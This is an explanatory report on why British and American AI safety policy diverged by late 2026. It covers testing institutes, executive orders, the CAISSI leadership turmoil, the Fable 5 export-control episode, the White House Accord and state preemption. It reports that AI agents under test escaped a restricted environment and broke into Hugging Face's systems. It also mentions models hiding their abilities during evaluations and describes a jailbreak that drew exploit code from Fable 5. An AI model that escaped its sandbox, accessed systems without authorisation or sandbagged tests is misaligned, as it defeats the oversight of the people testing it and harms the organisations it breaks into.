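# Why governments differ on AI safety policy, and what a slowdown in Washington means for international cooperation

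## What counts as government engagement with AI safety?

AI safety policy is the work governments do to limit the harm that the most capable AI systems could cause, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. This field of government is barely three years old, and by late 2026 Britain and the United States, which started it, had moved far apart. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement on guardrails that keep humans in control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Three weeks earlier the Associated Press had reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department,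 had no permanent director and no new published research. The contrast is real, but a speech and a staffing problem are different kinds of evidence.

### Frontier AI and the bodies that test it

"Frontier AI" is a relative term, so a model can stop qualifying as newer models surpass it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or computing power. It also includes agents, which are systems built on a model that use software tools and can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. People also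 use "frontier" to describe the companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A changing definition is awkward for lawmakers. The EU's AI Act was proposed in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, to address problems such as facial recognition. Legislators then had to rework it to cover general-purpose models. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, recounted this history in September 2026, based on New York Times reporting.

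An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three had technical staff inside government, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Most of the institutes' work relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing means running these tests before a model's public release.

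In outline, a developer gives the institute access to a model, and the examiners set it tasks in areas where success would be worrying and try to break its safeguards. In work published in May 2024, the British institute tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could carry out chains of actions that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round their restrictions. The institute may share its findings with policymakers and the company, and the company decides what happens next. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for releases.

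Agents have made evaluation harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An examiner who does not follow every step can miss a serious mistake made along the way. A more serious problem is that a model might conceal its abilities during a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even compulsory evaluation would not be enough in that case.

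American car safety officials test cars by crashing them and publish the results, and they also regulate manufacturers by setting standards. An AI safety institute does only the testing. It may publish what it finds, but it cannot order a developer to change a model. The European Commission's AI Office evaluates models and also helps to enforce the AI Act, under which the authorities can demand information, order corrections, fine a company and, as a last resort, keep a model off the European market.

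Araujo and colleagues see practical advantages in a testing body without powers. It can stay small and expert, and it avoids the political fights that come with regulating a valuable industry. They also suggest that its place inside government helps it negotiate access, since companies that refuse may face stronger rules later. But that threat works only while companies believe a law might come, so a government that rules out legislation weakens its own testers' leverage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a further problem, which is that an institute that depends on companies' goodwill risks being captured by them, and the appetite for harder enforcement shrinks.

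### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain provided the model for government engagement with AI safety. In April 2023 the UK government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, the last day of an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute, set up to test new models before and after release, as the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

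The summit produced two separate agreements. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, accepting that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration placed no legal duty on any company.

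On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before and after release. The governments also aimed to invest in public testing capacity, share results where relevant and work towards common standards "in due course", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, listed ten countries and the EU on the government side, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the other. Elon Musk's xAI was represented at the day's sessions but is not on that list. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had signed the declaration the day before, but China was absent on the second day and did not join the testing agreement, the news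 site Rappler reported.

The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised it would work "in lockstep" with the British one. Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one, and an international network was forming to link them. The institutes had unequal resources from the start. Britain had committed around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

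### Six yardsticks

Government engagement with AI safety includes money and staff, access to models, published findings, binding legal duties, enforcement, and diplomacy. These are worth assessing separately because one can increase while another decreases.

Money and staff are the easiest measures of engagement to count, but they are easy to misread. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The Associated Press (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. But the American institute also had $10 million in 2024, under President Biden, so the small sum alone is not evidence of a recent retreat. The extra £500 million that Burnham's office cited in November is not all for AISI, because it covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier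 testing.

Access varies by which models examiners see, how early they see them and on whose terms. The British institute has taken part in pre-release testing at a level that *Signals in the Noise* considers unmatched by any other independent body. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stresses that the companies grant this access at their own discretion and can withdraw it at any time. Good access one year is therefore weak evidence of good access the next.

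Published findings let outsiders judge whether government testing is substantive, but *Frontier AI Auditing* calls public reporting on government-led assessments "uncommon and limited". AISI is a partial exception. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, issued in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. A government may have good reasons to withhold a finding about biological weapons, so a lack of published findings does not prove that testing has stopped, but it does leave legislators and the public unable to check the work.

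A measure imposes a legal duty if a company would break the law by refusing to comply. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law enforces. The content of a duty matters as much as its existence. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content bind companies, but they do not address whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. Enforcement also requires officials with the expertise and the will to use their powers, and a government can lack both for years after a statute is passed.

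Diplomacy is probably the measure of engagement on which governments can most easily look good. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, and the Bletchley Declaration left every signatory free to do as it liked. An agreement that changes what testers share with one another or what companies must do would be stronger evidence of engagement.

The European Union looks far more engaged than Britain if only legislation counts, but less engaged if only testing counts. Britain funds one of the best-resourced testing bodies in the world but has passed no law on frontier developers. In December 2026 it still wanted an international agreement before dedicated legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The EU passed a comprehensive law in 2024, then postponed its rules on high-risk uses, which are among the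 law's most important. In September 2026 the Commission's unit for AI safety had only about 40 people.

A wider survey, the World Internet Conference's report, found a similar pattern. It assessed 24 countries on its own 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verifying that companies comply, and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The survey is limited as evidence because its writing group came mostly from institutions in Beijing, it is explicitly not a ranking of countries, and it relies on published arrangements, which reveal less about how governments use them. The pattern is still plausible, because founding an office is quicker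 and less contentious than inspecting a company.

### The incidents of 2026

The lack of arrangements for reporting incidents began to matter in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Antena 3 reported that in July, models OpenAI was still testing got out of a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

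The Associated Press reported that by November, Silicon Valley companies had disclosed their models' involvement in other troubling cyberattacks that year, while CAISSI kept a low profile on safety testing.

In November, Burnham told members of Parliament that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools". His office was more cautious, saying that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI but that investigations were continuing. The authorities had not identified the attacker. The attack may turn out to be ordinary crime with better tools, which would make it a problem of misuse and provide little evidence about whether developers can contain their own agents.

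In focusing on pre-deployment testing, governments had assumed that the danger reaches the public when a model is released, but in the Hugging Face breach the harm came from the testing itself. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model's release in Europe, so the incident fell into a grey area, according to Antena 3. A government that imposes no reporting duty also relies on companies to disclose such incidents voluntarily.

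Governments drew different lessons. Burnham wanted other states to accept guardrails that included prompt reporting of incidents. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners spent September considering whether to tighten the rules or whether doing so alone would hurt Europe too much, but reached no conclusion. That month, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

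## Has AI safety policy in Washington slowed down?

At the end of 2024, a federal order required American AI developers to test their systems and report to the government, and the government's testing institute had a director. Two years later, the order was no longer in force, and the institute had no director and had stopped publishing its findings. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against a newly released AI model, and the developer took it offline worldwide. This suggests that the administration still had some interest in the dangers of AI.

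### Two presidents, two executive orders

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters (2026) took as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation. The revocation is the easiest of the changes in Washington to assess because it removed an existing legal duty.

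The testing institute continued after the change of president, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025. The director of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already left, so neither had a permanent head (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* reports that the department was moving its focus away from overall safety and that the renamed centre would "ensure US dominance" of AI standards.

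Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations that hold back American leadership. The record up to this point fits the claim of a slowdown quite well.

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to treat the most capable models as a security problem. Trump planned to sign an order on them on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and from technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June. It gave the government 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology,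 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for developers. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the scheme can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

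Trump ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. He also left the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, with only a right to be consulted. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* cited reports that officials had pushed to keep national security work on AI with the traditional security agencies.

That choice has drawn criticism over expertise. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology objected in a CIO Dive report that neither AI nor cybersecurity was a core competency of the Treasury. He blamed the administration's earlier cuts to cybersecurity agencies. If he is right, the security officials who receive the work may not be able to do it.

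### A testing centre without a director

CAISSI, formerly called CAISI, still has the $10 million a year it had under Biden. The models it has to examine have become far more capable since then, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, the Associated Press reported.

The centre's leadership is in worse shape. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting that Slashdot excerpted in *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. Technical experts on frontier models often come from the few companies that build them, so a political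 test like this shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned on 20 July, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason and promised a new director "in the coming weeks". The department made Arvind Raman acting director, although he had become director of NIST only in June and kept that job. The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November.

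Fall may never have had full control of the centre. A senior Commerce official told the news site The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had in April invited two White House officials to manage it jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

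The centre's access to models, by contrast, seems to have grown. On 6 May NIST announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements for evaluations before release, although it later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that these voluntary agreements focus on national security risks, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

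The public reports stopped a month later. Cairncross and other officials told the centre to halt publication until the agencies had put the June order into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing is an unsigned online tracker, and its claim about who gave the instruction needs better support. It also counted more than 40 published evaluations and said that companies would keep submitting models. The Associated Press independently confirmed that publication had ended and that in August Congress began asking why. The deadline for the new testing process was 1 August, so a pause tied to the order should have been short, but the reports had not resumed three months after that date.

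The name CAISSI, which officials were using by October, matters less than it may seem, because Trump had told the executive branch in Executive Order 14434 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies and existing rules still apply, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

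On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

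### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The government intervened in model releases in 2026, and the best-documented case began a week after Trump signed the June order. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

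On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

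The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including some of its own older and smaller ones, could also reproduce the exploit.

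If those tests are sound, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion and supplied most of the public detail about the episode. The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic to the government, arguing that if the safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 might pose risks that would lead officials to step in with any other technology.

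Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. It said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

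As conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

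The political history between Anthropic and the White House probably doesn't fully explain the directive, because the government also intervened in an OpenAI release that month. At its request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". A request is milder than an order, but officials had slowed the releases of two rival companies within weeks.

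The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. The directive also fits poorly with the voluntary approach Trump had adopted ten days before. The June order had not changed federal departments' existing legal authority. In practice, the government kept the power to stop a release but declined to write down when it would use it. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

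The directive was odd as a safety measure. It singled out foreign nationals, so an American could in principle have kept using a model whose safeguards the government distrusted. That makes sense if the worry is Chinese or Russian intelligence, which Sobhan gives as the administration's stated concern, but much less sense if the worry is criminals at home or a model that acts against its makers' wishes. The timing was also odd. The US government and Britain's AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet Washington acted three days after it, based on another company's report. Either the testers had missed the technique or officials disagreed about how much it mattered, and the public cannot tell which.

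### Promises and task forces after September

The White House Accord of 29 September came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies made four commitments, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) listed:

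- to put in place robust internal controls that monitor what their AI systems can do;
- to set up internal teams for this work;
- to work with independent outside auditors;
- to create an independent committee that oversees the teams doing the checks.

The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This promise is closer to the problem of losing control of AI agents than anything in the June order. Trump called the Accord morally binding, meaning that no court will enforce it, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

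On 3 December, officials met the signatories and the White House announced deadlines, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines partly answer the question of how anyone would monitor compliance. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

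Setting dates is an improvement, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. But the announced milestones apply only to the companies, which choose their own auditors and review themselves through their own board committees. The Associated Press pointed out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or not use them at all. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role remains for government testing if companies are also encouraged to run or buy their own evaluations.

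Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other named members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force is evidence that AI has become a priority at the top of government, but weaker evidence that safety has, because Trump gave it the task of keeping America in the lead. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, also presents AI as a race the country intends to win.

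The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and deal with Clayton's group. Its job also includes advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum targets foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

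This could strengthen enforcement against misuse, but it creates no new duty for a developer whose model behaves dangerously. The National Law Review cautioned that the effect is not yet clear. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI case or bring charges, which could slow investigations.

Trump has also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks now serves on the president's technology advisory council, which appears to be the same body. If so, Sacks, who reportedly argued against the broader version of the June order, will help write the report.

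### Withered, or moved out of sight?

These events could mean that federal safety work has dwindled and the new task forces are mostly for show, or that the work continues but security officials now do it out of public view. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy leans towards the second reading. In its view, the administration governs AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and procurement, without building a regulatory regime.

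Defenders of the change have a reasonable case. Some told the Associated Press that an office closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money, which might well help a body that has had neither. Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. The White House presents its voluntary approach as a partnership with the private sector that gets the best and safest technology into use quickly.

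The critics worry more about who controls the secrecy than about secrecy itself. Officials who answer to the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, and no outsider would know. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief showed a push to leave model safety to executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make policy in the public interest. Burns's dismissal after four days lends some support to the critics' concern, because the reported objection was to his former employer.

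Fairly good evidence suggests that testing has continued. CAISI's researchers were examining Anthropic's safeguards in the second half of June, after the reported instruction to stop publishing, and in October Reuters still described the centre as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. It is harder to judge how much work remains. With $10 million, an acting director who also runs its parent body, and three senior officials leaving, CAISI is poorly placed to do more than before.

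The strongest objection to the idea that safety work has simply moved is that only part of it is known to have continued elsewhere. The centre's agreements with developers covered biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, but the classified process in the June order measures only cyber capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new framework might build on the centre's existing evaluations, which would keep some of the other expertise in use, but the order doesn't require this. The case that Washington has slowed down is weak for cyber risk, because officials have claimed early access to models, held back two releases and brought in the NSA. For biological and chemical risks, the public record since June shows a small, leaderless office and no new findings. For AI agents that escape their makers' control, the danger exposed by the summer's incidents, the administration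 is relying on auditors whom the companies will hire.

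## Why does the White House resist binding rules, and who in the United States pushes the other way?

The Trump administration relies on company promises because it believes binding rules would slow American developers and help China catch up. It also wants one light national standard to replace the growing number of state AI laws. Many state governments, members of both parties in Congress and, since September 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies want stricter rules.

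### The case against binding rules

The strongest version of the administration's argument starts with the limited reach of American law. If developers in the United States had to wait for a regulator before training or releasing a model, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The world might then get systems that were no safer and belonged to a rival power. Legislators would also be guessing about a technology that changes every few months, and a test written into American law in 2026 could become as outdated as the first draft of the EU's AI Act did. The government can also act without a new statute, since export controls were enough to take Fable 5 offline in June.

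Some people who want to slow AI down share the worry about China. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, but he also wrote in his essay about slowing China down and widening the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. So part of the disagreement is about how much of that lead the United States can give up for safety.

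The administration's chip policy doesn't fit its argument well. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, from licensing records released by a Republican committee chairman, that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. Still, if the administration thought a few months' delay at home could decide the race, it would have good reason not to license those sales.

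The complaint about state laws is more practical. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He argued that such conflicts cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state.

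The CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The point about small businesses is sounder, but it matters little for frontier safety, because a law on the most capable models can exempt every company too small to train one.

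### Advisers, donors and the events of September

Venture capitalists David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan held the main AI posts in the White House at the start of Trump's second term, Sacks as AI czar and Krishnan as senior policy adviser. The Associated Press noted that their expertise was in technology investment, not the technical evaluation of models. Both had stepped down by the autumn of 2026, but Trump remained hostile to regulation, so his position probably never depended on them alone.

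Outside government, the best-funded advocate of a single national framework is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It announced about $100 million in funding at its launch in August 2025 and supports candidates from both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accused it of trying to scare lawmakers away from regulating the industry at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

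By September 2026 both the president and the donors were under pressure. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a little-known Anthropic employee, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI development. The Associated Press wrote that Trump made a series of policy changes after the resignation, including creating the Super Intelligence Force, but the timing doesn't establish that the resignation caused them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and an election was weeks away. Any of these could have influenced the White House, and their effects are hard to separate.

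Trump's policy on AI seems to have changed more than his opinion of the danger. When Amodei and others proposed slowing down, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". Later that month he signed the White House Accord. The simplest explanation is that he signed it to answer public alarm without imposing a legal duty on developers.

In September, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million to Leading the Future, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the New York Times. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October AI super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

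### The fight over preemption

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one and cannot be enforced. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has pursued its campaign through many channels.

The most direct attempt to block state AI laws was in Congress, where a 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, so almost every Republican senator voted against a measure that much of the technology industry wanted.

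Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Trump then used his own powers against state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

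Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission has this authority. No court had settled the question by late November. The pressure may have worked anyway in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law in May, before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, dropped important safety and testing requirements.

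Congress is debating what kind of preemption a federal law should contain. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

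On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing that ban with "floor preemption", under which stricter state rules would survive and only weaker ones would give way to federal law. A state could then require faster incident reports than the federal law does, which the July version would have blocked. But companies would still face much of the patchwork of state rules they complain about, and someone, probably a court, would have to decide which of two differently designed laws protects people more.

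Opposition to broad preemption crosses party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He objected to the original bill's time limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI". PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November on behalf of governors of both parties.

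### What state laws ask of developers

California and New York have the best-known state laws on frontier safety. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has largely the same requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

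Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires a company to say what it will do about a dangerous model and to be truthful about it, but gives the state no power to block the release. That is a modest burden for companies of this size, which makes it harder to believe that state safety rules threaten American leadership. A more serious worry is that fifty states could each pass their own version.

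In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, under which the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. But certifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient.

Fiefia's bill in Utah would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. Utah legislators are debating whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor, a problem the White House Accord does not resolve.

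Other states may follow, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had already signed a broad AI law in 2026, even though the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, Scripps News). By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress takes over in January.

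In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger over AI data centres with helping Democrats win. Two polls seem to conflict on this. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But AI came last among voters' reasons for their choice, at 1 per cent, in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

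Both results can be right. The exit poll let people rate AI as important alongside other issues, while Cygnal's figure reflects what drove their vote. Someone who worries about AI but votes on food prices would count in the first figure but probably not in the second. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres in the same question, so its 56 per cent includes people whose main concern was their electricity bill.

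Other evidence suggests that AI was a secondary influence, since the swings against Republicans were broad enough to be explained without it. CBS News (2026) interviewed thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the preceding weeks and concluded that the vote was a referendum on Trump in which economic frustration hurt his party. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024, based on a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states.

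Local votes showed opposition to data centres more clearly. Opponents won 40 of 41 ballot contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But these contests were not a national sample. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

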